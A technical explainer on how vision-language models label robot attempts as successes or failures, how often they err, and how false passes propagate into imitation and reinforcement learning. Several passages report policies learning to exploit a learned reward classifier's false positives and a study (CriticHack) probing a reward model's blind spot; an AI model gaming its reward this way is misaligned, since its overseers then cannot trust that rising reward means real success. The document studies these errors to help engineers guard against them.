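# Errors in automatic labels for robot training and how they reach the policy

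## Learned models as labellers of robot training data

Robots learn much of what they do from labelled recordings, such as a video of a robot attempting a task, labelled with whether it succeeded, or a video of a person cooking, labelled with estimated finger positions. People once supplied most of these labels, but trained models now supply a growing share, and their mistakes can end up in the robot's behaviour.

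Suppose a robot arm makes 1,000 attempts to open a drawer, and a camera films each one. (An attempt is one execution of a task from start to end; papers also call it a rollout, episode or trajectory.) A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and outputs text or scores, receives each video with the instruction and marks the attempt pass or fail. Engineers train the arm on these marks without anyone watching the videos. If the VLM marked some failed attempts as passes, the arm learns from those too.

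In *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024) ran nearly this loop on five real arms. In their system, SOAR, a VLM picked tasks to practise, such as "open the drawer", and then judged from the final camera frame whether each attempt had succeeded. Retraining on the attempts it passed raised the average success rate over ten scenes from 28% to 57%. The researchers checked 546 of the verdicts by hand and found that about a fifth were wrong. A labeller with this error rate can evidently still be useful, at least in a system whose designers planned for its mistakes, as SOAR's did.

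### How a label reaches the policy

A policy is the learned function that turns a robot's observations into actions. The observations are mostly camera images, often with an instruction, and the actions are small movements of the arm and gripper, several per second. A policy built on a VLM is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). Training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, and can use a label as a target for the policy to copy or as a reward for it to maximise.

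Copying is imitation learning. Given an observation *o*, an instruction *l* and the actions *a* that someone recorded at that point, training raises the probability that the policy π assigns to those actions, averaged over a dataset *D*:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,l,a)\sim D}\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o,l)$$

This is the objective in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the report on a large VLA from Xiaomi. A labeller can supply *l*, if a model wrote the instruction, or *a*, if a model worked out the motion from video. Verdicts of pass and fail come in differently, because they decide which recordings count at all. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, write this as a weight *w* on the copying error ℓ:

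$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w(o,a)\,\ell(\theta;o,a)\,\big]$$

Every moment of a passed attempt gets *w* = 1 and every moment of a failed one gets *w* = 0. A wrongly passed attempt at the drawer therefore has the same weight as a real success, and each movement in it becomes a target under the instruction "open the drawer". Zhou and colleagues use this example to explain why a policy that takes the instruction directly is harmed by false passes. Their policy steers towards a goal image instead. In training, that image can be a later frame of the same recording, so a failed attempt to open the drawer is still a correct example of how to reach wherever the arm ended up.

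In reinforcement learning the policy learns by trial, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more frequent. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, give the usual formal statement, in which training seeks the policy with the largest expected reward:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

Here *r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step *t*, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In robotics the reward often comes once, for the whole attempt, and it can then be the label the VLM gives the video. The subscript π on the expectation means that the average is over attempts the policy itself produces. The policy can therefore drift during reinforcement learning towards situations in which labelling mistakes happen, whereas a fixed imitation dataset contains a fixed number of them.

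### Four kinds of automatic label

A labeller, then, is a trained perception model whose outputs serve as training labels for a policy. Labellers differ in the question they answer.

The drawer case needs an outcome label, which records whether the attempt succeeded. A labeller that produces this label is a success judge. If it instead gives a graded score, which reinforcement learning then maximises, it is a reward model. In SOAR's judge, a language model rewrote the task as a question, such as whether the green block is in the brown bowl. The VLM then described the image, and the language model converted the description to true or false.

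An instruction label describes what happened in a recording that has no caption or a poor one. For Xiaomi-Robotics-1, people carrying handheld grippers recorded more than 100,000 hours of manipulation. The pipeline cut each recording into segments of equal length, and a VLM described how the grippers and objects had changed within each segment. This description becomes the instruction *l* in the imitation formula.

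Object and scene labels are boxes around objects, tracks of their movement, and states such as the colour of a traffic light. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) introduced the self-driving benchmark nuPlan, which gets its tracks from an offline perception system. It then infers that a light is green from road users moving through the junction in the direction the light controls.

An action label gives the motion itself. Video of people working with their hands contains no robot commands, so these have to be reconstructed. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, reconstructed them for most of 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Off-the-shelf software estimated the camera's path and the position of 21 points on the hand. Combining the two gave the wrist's path through the room, with the wearer's head movements removed. An optimisation step then converted the hand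 points into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom, and the policy learned to predict the wrist motion and the joint angles. Each step can introduce errors. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports that hidden fingers, ambiguous depth in single-camera images and camera-tracking errors can distort the estimated paths or make them drift, which can corrupt the robot actions derived from them.

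### Cost and scale

The most obvious reason to use learned models as labellers is that they cost less than people. *Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models* (2024) reports that labelling 31,000 robot recordings with NILS, an instruction labeller, cost about 200 US dollars, against an estimated 5,000 for crowd workers. Human labels also contain errors, such as a link to a YouTube video entered as an instruction in the crowd-sourced labels of BridgeData V2, a widely used robot dataset.

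A small laboratory could pay sixteen cents, but at the size of current datasets time is an obstacle as well. Xiaomi's pipeline captioned 100,000 hours of video in roughly two weeks. One person would need about fifty working years to watch it once at normal speed. Collections of human video are also approaching this size. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists one of more than 35,000 hours, part of it from robots, and another of about 44,000.

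In reinforcement learning, the robot produces new data to label for as long as training lasts. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, estimated that a typical run involves tens or even hundreds of thousands of camera states, too many for a person to label one by one. Engineers could instead write a reward formula by hand or add hardware, such as an accelerometer on a door to detect that it had moved, but they had to redo that work for each new task.

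Some researchers also argue that errors matter less as the data grow. Zheng and colleagues call their hand estimates noisy but hold that the scale and variety of the data make up for it. Robot performance rose steadily as they increased the video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. This result supports collecting more video, but it is weaker evidence for ignoring errors, because the experiment varied the amount of data and not its accuracy. It doesn't show how much better the policy would have been with cleaner labels. The team also added 829 hours of precisely tracked hand motion to anchor the rest.

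### From task classifiers to general reward models

Learned success classifiers are older than VLMs. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) let the user provide example states of the finished task instead of writing a reward formula. They trained a classifier to distinguish these examples from the states that the policy reached, and used its output as the reward. They already knew that a policy can learn to exploit the classifier in the simpler approach, where engineers train it once without updating it.

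Singh and colleagues applied the idea to a real robot arm a year later. The reward was the logarithm of the classifier's probability that the current image shows success. Between 25 and 75 times in a run, the system showed the user the unlabelled image that the classifier rated most likely to be a success, and asked whether it was one. They reasoned that a policy trained to maximise reward would exploit false positives, so a person should check for those errors. With one to four hours of practice, the arm learned to push mugs onto a coaster, put books on a shelf and drape cloth over an object. But each task needed its own classifier and new examples to train it.

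In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) framed success detection as answering a question in ordinary language about whether the robot had completed a given task. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a VLM from DeepMind, on clips with yes-or-no answers from human raters. They used the same method for a simulated house, a real robot arm and head-camera videos of people, but fine-tuned a separate model for each. In the first two domains, these models were more accurate than purpose-built detectors when the wording was unfamiliar or the camera view changed. The following year, SOAR used a VLM that had not been trained to detect success.

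General reward models appeared in 2026. Lee and colleagues trained a model on 45,000 scored episodes, covering many robots, to grade a whole attempt from 1 to 5. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on over a million recordings from 21 types of robot to estimate progress and the probability of success at every frame. They used it both as a reward for reinforcement learning and as a filter on imitation data.

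These models themselves learned partly from automatic labels. Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so Lee and colleagues made failure examples by pairing a video with a different instruction or by cutting the video short; people verified only the test set. Liang and colleagues assumed that progress in an expert demonstration rises evenly with time, so frame *t* of *T* gets the target *t*/*T*, even if the demonstrator paused there. In 2019 a user could correct a classifier for one task during training. A general reward model is now often frozen during policy training, and its systematic errors presumably reach every policy trained with it.

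### Describing a labeller's errors

Label errors are easy to confuse with perception errors that happen while the robot runs. A perception error, such as glare hiding the drawer handle so that the gripper closes on air, can make an attempt fail, but it leaves the policy unchanged and the next attempt may succeed. A label error occurs if glare causes a success judge to label a failed attempt as a success. Training on that label changes the policy's parameters, so the fault remains after the glare has gone and the judge is no longer running. The same VLM can be involved in both kinds of error, since some systems also use a judge during operation to decide whether the robot should try again.

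Four counts describe the errors in outcome labels. The table below gives these counts for the 1,000 drawer attempts. After rounding, they reproduce the rates that Zhou and colleagues found in their hand check.

| | Marked pass | Marked fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| Real failure | 210 | 430 | 640 |
| Total | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of real successes that the judge passes, here 360 of 360, or 1.0. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it passes, here 210 of 640, or 0.33. Precision is the share of passed attempts that are real successes. Here it is 360 of 570, or 0.63, so more than a third of the passed attempts are failures.

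Precision, unlike the other two, depends on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose the initial policy, before any training on the automatic labels, opens the drawer in only 100 of the 1,000 attempts. With the same TPR and FPR, the judge passes those 100 and about 295 failures, so precision drops to about 25%. The same judge therefore gives a weaker policy a training set with a higher proportion of failures labelled as successes.

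Many judges produce a score, and an attempt passes if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. Guo and colleagues, for instance, use the VLM's probability for the answer "yes" as the score. Raising the threshold lowers the FPR but usually lowers the TPR too. To compare judges without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A judge that can only answer pass or fail has two possible scores. If ties count as half, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, which is about 0.84 in the table. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen models as judges on recordings from fourteen sources, and the best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77.

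These numbers don't show whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors don't depend on the situation once the true label is given. The errors here would be random if each of the 640 failed drawer attempts had the same one-in-three chance of a pass, whether the gripper slipped, missed the handle or never moved. Systematic errors recur in particular situations, such as when an object is hidden from the camera or sits next to a similar-looking one. This would be the case if the arm had opened the drawer above the one in the instruction in all 210 false passes. The table would be identical in both cases, but in the second, the false passes would all teach the policy the same wrong behaviour.

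Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the second case in *CriticHack*. They told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer and scored its attempts with Robometer. Some attempts opened the upper drawer instead. This is a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the right action on an object that the instruction did not name. For the initial policy, Robometer's AUROC was .850 over all attempts, but .539, barely better than chance, for successes against wrong-object failures alone. The overall figure mainly reflects easy cases, because only about one failure in six was a wrong-object failure, and most of the others made almost no progress and were easy to score low.

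## How often vision-language models misjudge a robot's success

A success judge usually works from a handful of still images and one sentence, which is less than a person standing beside the robot would have. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, built a judge of this kind from a VLM with openly available weights. The system takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and adds the last frame from any other camera. The prompt gives the instruction and defines success as having completed it by the end, so an object that the robot picks up and then drops counts as a failure. The model computes a raw score *z* for each of two possible answers, "true" and "false", and the system converts the pair into a probability:

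$$p(\text{success}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}/T}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}/T}+e^{z_{\text{false}}/T}}$$

*T* is a constant, here 0.9, that Chen fitted on separate recordings so that the probabilities would match observed success rates more closely. Two further correction terms are almost zero. An attempt passes if its probability is above 0.5.

Other judges give a grade. The RoboReward models of Lee and colleagues output a whole number from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, a 4 means the final state misses one minor requirement, and a 5 means it meets every requirement. Robometer makes each progress estimate from eight frames sampled from the video so far.

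The choice of frames affects how accurately a model judges success. On robots and laboratories that were new to it, RoboJev's AUROC was 0.890 with the usual frames and 0.776 with only the final one. SOAR's judge used only the final frame. The VLM that Chen started from reached 0.880 with four frames and 0.900 with ten, although the prompt's wording also differed between those runs. Even ten frames from a one-minute attempt are more than six seconds apart, long enough for a spill to happen between them.

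The camera's framing also affects accuracy, because the part of the image that shows whether the robot succeeded can be a few dozen pixels wide. Navasardyan and colleagues had a VLM mark that region using four frames and the instruction, then gave the judge only that region. The balanced accuracy of their strongest judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

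### Grades from 1 to 5

In January 2026 Lee and colleagues published RoboRewardBench, a test of how well VLMs grade whole attempts. It has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, and a person checked the correct grade of each one. The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's grade and the correct grade:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i - r_i|$$

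RoboReward 8B had the lowest error of the 22 models tested, at 0.665. GPT-5 had an error of 0.811, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, had an error of 0.906. For comparison, a judge that answered 3 every time would have an error of 1.2 if all five grades were equally common.

A judge's average error is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. An error of 0.665 could mean that two attempts in three are one grade off, or that one in six is four grades off. The second judge would be a much worse source of rewards, since it would sometimes give full marks to a failed attempt. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did this when a real robot arm was instructed to pull out a drawer. The gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model graded the attempt 5 out of 5. In another attempt the arm opened the drawer, and the model graded it 2. When Lee and colleagues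 asked the model to describe the two videos, its description of the failed attempt included a grasp and a pull that had not happened. Its description of the successful attempt stopped with the gripper in front of the handle.

The errors also differ widely between robots and scenes. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place recordings and 1.394 on a set in which two arms handle a towel. On the towel recordings, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had an error of 2.070, well above what always answering 3 would normally give. The models also do badly on different recordings. On a set that includes laying a table and using a coffee machine, the model ranked first overall had an error of 1.200, while Gemini 3 Flash had 0.100. These subsets are small, often with 60 to 100 episodes, but gaps this wide are unlikely to be noise. The overall ranking is therefore of little help in choosing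 a judge for a particular robot.

The overall error also gives each of the 23 source datasets equal weight. RoboArena, the only one made up of ordinary policy attempts graded by people, supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 episodes but counts for about 4% of the result. Eight of the twelve models listed in the main results did worse on it than overall, including RoboReward 8B (0.768) and GPT-5 (1.028). The failures in the other datasets are recordings of successful attempts that were paired with a different instruction or cut short. GPT-5 mini helped to design these examples and rejected those it judged to be wrongly graded, and the human checkers saw its reasoning. It came second in the ranking, with an error of 0.691. Its role in preparing the examples may have improved its score, since an untuned 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL, did slightly better than it on RoboArena.

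January's ranking is out of date. *FLORA* (2026), published in October, reports errors for newer models and for its own reward model, Flora-Rewarder.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.400 | *FLORA*, October |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 | *FLORA*, October |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | Lee and colleagues, January |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.780 | *FLORA*, October |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | Lee and colleagues, January |
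| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | Lee and colleagues, January |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.882 | *FLORA*, October |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | Lee and colleagues, January |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.996 | *FLORA*, October |

The best general model has clearly improved, but later releases are not always better graders. Comparisons between the two sets of results need care, because different evaluators can measure very different errors for the same model. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports an error of 1.11 for RoboReward 8B, and 0.72 after its whole-number grades were replaced with continuous ones. *Robo2Process* (2026) reports 0.996 for the same model on the RoboArena episodes, where Lee and colleagues measured 0.768. These discrepancies are larger than most of the gaps in the table.

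### Rankings and verdicts on unfamiliar robots

A reward model doesn't need the exact grade if it can put better attempts above worse ones. Liang and colleagues tested this for Robometer on new recordings from three institutions, with 976 attempts in all. Within each task they compared the order of the model's final scores with the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Their measure was Kendall's τ<sub>a</sub>:

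$$\tau_a = \frac{C-D}{N}$$

*C* is the number of pairs in the right order, *D* the number in the wrong order and *N* the total number of pairs. Robometer scored 0.64, which would mean it ordered 82% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. RoboReward 8B scored 0.47. Part of this difference may come from RoboReward's coarse scale, since two attempts with the same grade add nothing to *C*. Newer models score higher here too. *FLORA* reports 0.823 for GPT-6 Astra.

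Liang and colleagues also tested failure detection on 100 attempts by one robot arm, of which 70 had failed. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Robometer averaged 0.81 over seven tasks, RoboReward 4B 0.74 and GPT-5 mini 0.33. Robometer's F1 was 0.94 for moving a banana, 0.76 for pulling out a tissue and 0.58 for folding a towel. If failure is the class to detect, as is usual in such tests, a detector that called all 100 attempts failures would have an F1 of 0.82, slightly above Robometer's average, because its precision would be 0.7 and its recall 1. Robometer did better than the alternatives, but these results don't show how many real successes it would throw away.

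Navasardyan and colleagues found the same problem in the published results of another judge, RoboFAC-7B. Its developers had reported 80.6% accuracy on a test set in which about 80% of the attempts were failures. In FailBench, on a balanced sample from the same source, the model labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

A judge that always gives the same answer gets a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall score on FailBench, 0.77, which means that its error rates on successes and failures average 23%. It scored 0.90 on one source and 0.60 on the recordings of precise assembly, where no other model did better. Three quarters of FailBench's failures happened naturally, so it is a better guide to everyday use than a test built from altered instructions.

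FailBench also tested five specialised judges, and all of them did worse than the general VLMs they were built from. RoboReward 8B scored 0.619 and its base model, Qwen3-VL, scored 0.675, even though RoboReward had easily outscored Qwen3-VL on RoboRewardBench. The extra training apparently made RoboReward better at grading recordings like those in its own dataset but somewhat worse at grading others.

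Chen's results, which include newer models, suggest something similar. After fine-tuning on about 52,600 episodes, RoboJev had an AUROC of 0.993 and a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 attempts by the SO-101, a robot model in its training data. On 459 attempts from eight unfamiliar combinations of laboratory, robot and camera, the figures fell to 0.890 and 78.2%. The untuned VLM did about as well on those attempts, with 0.900 and 79.4%. It is a stronger baseline than the purpose-built detectors that the fine-tuned judges of Du and colleagues beat in 2023.

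On those 459 attempts, the newest general models reached balanced accuracies of 77.8% (GPT-6 Astra), 79.1% (GPT-6.1 Sol) and 73.9% (Claude Opus 5.5). They received only four frames per attempt, so these are probably not their best results. On the SO-101, also with four frames, all three scored between 91.9% and 93.3%. None of them had Chen's fine-tuning, so the SO-101 recordings must be easier to judge, and unfamiliarity cannot explain all of RoboJev's drop.

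RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable on the unfamiliar recordings. They differed from the real success rate by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with 3 on the SO-101, and often understated the chance of success. Robometer ranked the unfamiliar attempts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.818, but its balanced accuracy was only 59.8% because Chen's threshold of 0.5 was poorly placed for those recordings.

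Some recordings don't show clearly whether the robot succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 public videos, and that person could not decide on 65 of them. RoboJev's 93.3% accuracy covers only the other 135. A judge that labels training data automatically must also label the unclear videos, unless its designers let it abstain.

### Causes of the errors

Different models seem to misjudge the same attempts more often than chance would predict. Navasardyan and colleagues set aside two models that answered "failure" to almost everything and found 59 attempts that the other eleven all got wrong. If those models' errors were independent, fewer than one such attempt would be expected. Some of the 59 may have wrong labels in the source data, since the team inspected only about a quarter of the benchmark by hand. But the differences between data sources and the examples that follow also suggest that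 the errors are systematic, since most known causes are specific to particular situations.

One cause of misjudgment is the instruction, which leads the judge to expect the task it describes. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked for rewards for "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a short program that measured how much the image changed between frames, so any movement earned a reward. They attribute this to training on human feedback, which makes models reluctant to contradict a user's assumptions. That explanation is plausible, but a single example can't establish it. Navasardyan and colleagues saw a similar tendency in Gemma-4-31B, the strongest judge whose reasoning they could read. It often identified a reason for doubt but still judged the attempt a success. One verdict on a failed stacking attempt ended, "Is there any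 reason to believe it failed? No." The model's reasoning was longer on average before wrong answers than before right ones.

A judge can overrate an attempt by a wide margin. In one case in *TrustRoboReward* (2026), the correct grade was 1, but RoboReward 4B gave a 4 and RoboReward 8B gave a 5. Other judges underrate attempts. Two of the specialised models in FailBench labelled almost every attempt a failure, and RoboJev underestimated success on unfamiliar robots. A team would need to measure whether its own judge tends to overrate or underrate.

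#### Wrong objects

The evidence is mixed on whether VLMs detect that a robot has handled the wrong object. Navasardyan and colleagues report that general VLMs mostly detected when the robot handled the wrong item or one of the wrong colour, but they based this on an informal reading of a small share of the errors. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave its highest grade when the arm had picked up the wrong object. They also tested their own model, Robometer, by pairing videos with the instructions for other, randomly chosen tasks, and it gave these mismatched pairs low scores. Such pairs often differ in the action and the scene as well as the object, so they are easier to judge than a case where the robot uses the drawer directly above the right one. Luo and colleagues found Robometer close to chance in that case. Position may be harder for a judge to check than colour or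 kind of object. Either way, the labelling error is systematic, because it recurs whenever the robot makes the same mistake.

#### Near-misses, contact and depth

A near-miss looks almost the same as a success. In FailBench, Gemma-4-31B passed an attempt in which the robot carried a bolt to its hole but turned it only halfway. It also passed an attempt to put a toy in a drawer, even though whether the toy was inside or only at the opening was unresolved in its reasoning. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an arm that was holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it on the towel.

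In the monkey's case, the single camera's image doesn't show depth, which makes it hard to tell "above" from "on". The gripper's fingers can also hide contact by blocking the view of what they hold. This is probably why precise assembly was so hard for every model in FailBench. Four of its sources had recorded force or sound, which might have settled some of these cases, but the judges received only images and text. Extra cameras don't always help. In one attempt, some grapes appeared to be between the gripper's fingers from one angle but were plainly on the table from two others. Gemma-4-31B received all three views and judged the attempt a success.

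These errors are strongly systematic when the camera is fixed. The same spot is hidden in every attempt, so if a policy regularly stops just short of the goal, the vision-language model can mislabel each attempt as a success.

#### Order of events

Folding and unfolding a shirt produce much the same images in opposite order, and other tasks fail after nearly succeeding. In a FailBench recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma-4-31B's output described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. In a comparison by Liang and colleagues, a robot dropped a marker near a pen holder. Robometer's progress estimate fell sharply, while RoboReward's stayed high.

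Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, trace such errors to the way developers train reward models. The models learn mostly from expert demonstrations, in which progress is assumed to rise steadily, and then have to grade attempts in which it stalls or reverses. Liang and colleagues' results fit this account. RoboReward 8B's scores on successful videos rose with time almost as they should, with a correlation of 0.88, but the model did not do as well at ranking failures against successes. A version of Robometer trained only on rising progress had a τ<sub>a</sub> of 0.31. Training it to compare pairs of attempts as well raised this to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64.

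The judge can also miss a brief event that falls between two sampled frames. This error is the closest to random, because a slight difference in timing determines whether any frame shows the event. It becomes systematic if the robot always slips at the same stage of the task.

#### Wording

A vision-language model can score the same robot attempt differently when the instruction is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this with 2,390 real-robot attempts and 21,673 paraphrases, about nine for each attempt, and checked that each paraphrase kept the meaning. Some paraphrases changed single words, some the sentence structure, and some the way the instruction expressed the action and its goal. Since the video stayed the same, any change in the score meant that the model was wrong under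 at least one wording. Such changes were common in both commercial and open models, and some turned a failure into a success. They grew as the paraphrase moved further from the original. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce them, but scores from dedicated reward models were considerably steadier. This supports specialised training, which had poor results in FailBench.

A training run normally keeps one wording for each task. If "pull the drawer out" happens to make the vision-language model more likely to count failures as successes, that bias will apply to every attempt at that drawer. These errors might look random across many paraphrases, and averaging over several wordings could cancel some of them.

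## What a given rate of wrong success labels does to training

The effect of wrong labels on training is easiest to calculate when the errors are random. Many real errors are systematic, but the calculation still shows which error rate matters for each kind of training and gives a baseline for judging how much worse systematic errors are.

### Copying the attempts that pass

Take a policy that copies only the attempts that the judge passed, and let *p* be the true success rate. A share *p*·TPR of all attempts are successes that pass, and a share (1 − *p*)·FPR are failures that pass. Failures therefore make up this share of the kept data:

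$$\frac{(1-p)\,\text{FPR}}{p\,\text{TPR}+(1-p)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The share of failures in the kept data is one minus the judge's precision. Suppose the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, much better than any judge's overall result on FailBench. If the robot succeeds 10% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 100 successes and 900 failures. The judge passes 90 of the successes and 45 of the failures, so a third of the kept data are failures. If the robot succeeds half the time, the judge passes 450 successes and 25 failures, and the share drops to about 5%.

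| True success rate | Failures in kept data, TPR 90% and FPR 5% | Failures in kept data, TPR 70% and FPR 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 59% |
| 10% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 5% | 1% |

The stricter judge in the last column loses 20 more of the 100 successes at a 10% success rate, but it also removes 36 of the 45 false passes. The ratio of kept failures to kept successes shows why this is usually a good trade for imitation:

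$$\frac{\text{kept failures}}{\text{kept successes}}=\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}}$$

A usable judge might have a TPR anywhere between 50% and 100%, which changes the ratio by at most a factor of two. FPRs vary much more, with a fivefold difference between the two judges in the table. Random false negatives make the dataset smaller, but the robot can replace the lost successes by practicing more.

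A dataset that is one-third failures can still improve a policy. If the policy learned to reproduce the kept attempts in proportion to their frequency, it would succeed 67% of the time, up from 10%. By the same reasoning, any judge whose TPR exceeds its FPR would bring some improvement. Real policies probably do worse than this because they learn individual movements rather than whole attempts, so a fumbled grasp learned from a failure can spoil an attempt that would otherwise have worked.

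Liang and colleagues found some evidence that failures in the data do harm. They used several methods, including Robometer, to pick 100 clips per task from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot, and trained a policy on each selection. The other methods often found clips of the right task, but the team reports that more of these clips showed failed or clumsy attempts. On stirring a pot and opening a red drawer, the policies trained on Robometer's clips succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best alternative's clips. The comparison doesn't show how much harm a given share of failures does, because the training sets also differed in other ways.

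### The expected label in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use failed attempts too, because the policy learns from differences in reward. Let *r*\* be 1 for a real success and 0 for a real failure, and let *r̃* be the judge's label. A success receives the label 1 with probability TPR, and a failure receives it with probability FPR. The expected label is therefore:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\text{FPR}+J\,r^*,\qquad J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

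*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of language models, gives an equivalent formula. In those studies the judge, usually called a verifier, checks outputs such as maths answers or computer programs.

*J* is known as Youden's index. The first term, FPR, is the same for every attempt, so it doesn't affect how they compare. The expected difference between the label of a success and that of a failure is *J*, which would be 1 with perfect labels. A policy with true success rate *p* has an average label of FPR + *J*·*p*, so as long as *J* is positive, the policy with the highest true success rate also has the highest average label. If *J* is zero, successes and failures get the same label on average, and the labels carry no information about success. If *J* is negative, failures get higher labels on average, and training makes the policy worse.

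*J* also equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. FailBench's best judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, so its *J* was about 0.55, and random errors at that rate would leave more than half of the signal. The two judges in the table have a *J* of 0.85 and 0.69. The stricter judge gives cleaner data for imitation but a weaker average signal for reinforcement learning, so the choice of judge depends on how a team will use the labels.

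Some reinforcement learning methods rescale the labels before using them. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy makes a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt's score is its label minus the group's average label, divided by the standard deviation of the group's labels. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out for language models what random errors do to this score. Let *q* = FPR + *J*·*p* be the share of attempts that pass, and let σ be the standard deviation of the labels. The average score of a success minus the average score of a failure is then:

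$$\frac{\text{TPR}-q}{\sigma}-\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sigma}=\frac{J}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

They tested the effect of *J* by training a small language model to write Python programs and randomly flipping the verdicts of the programs' tests. The model solved 12.8% of held-out problems before training and 20.8% after training on correct verdicts. It reached 18.6% with *J* at 0.7 and only 13.4% with *J* at zero, and it fell to 0.16% with *J* at −0.1.

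Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors slow learning but don't change the final result, provided *J* is positive. They estimate that a *J* of 0.5 would roughly double the number of training steps, but their runs were too short to confirm that noisy training catches up. Gupta and Joshi add that random errors do lower the final result if the number of steps is fixed, or if a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. Robot training usually has a fixed budget. Doubling the steps takes a language model more computing time, but it requires twice as many attempts on a real arm, often with a person resetting the scene between them.

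Models also differ in how well they tolerate random errors, and *J* doesn't predict these differences. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a maths benchmark after training with the verdicts on 40% of the questions inverted, against 75.9% with correct verdicts. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were inverted, although *J* was still 0.4. In another study, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and some suspect that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. An improvement after training therefore doesn't prove that the labels carried information. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so the evidence is narrow even for language models.

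### Whether false positives do more harm

One percentage point of false positives lowers *J* as much as one percentage point of false negatives, but in experiments false positives have mostly done more damage.

A low success rate is one reason. Rad and colleagues compared two judges that both had a *J* of 0.3. The first made only false negatives (TPR 30%, FPR 0%), and the model trained on its verdicts reached 16.0%. The second made only false positives (TPR 100%, FPR 70%), and its model reached 14.6%. They link this gap to how fast the remaining mistakes disappear late in training, but their formula for that stage favours the second judge, whose model did worse in the experiment.

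The quantity *J*/σ fits the result better. At a success rate of 10%, the first judge passes 3% of attempts and the second passes 73%. Because the first judge's passes are rare and always correct, its *J*/σ is higher, at 1.76 compared with 0.68 for the second. At a success rate of 50%, *J*/σ is the same for both judges, and above that false negatives do more harm. The formula assumes large groups, but Rad and colleagues used groups of eight. At a 10% success rate, nearly four in five such groups would contain no pass from the first judge and so provide no training signal, which narrows the first judge's advantage.

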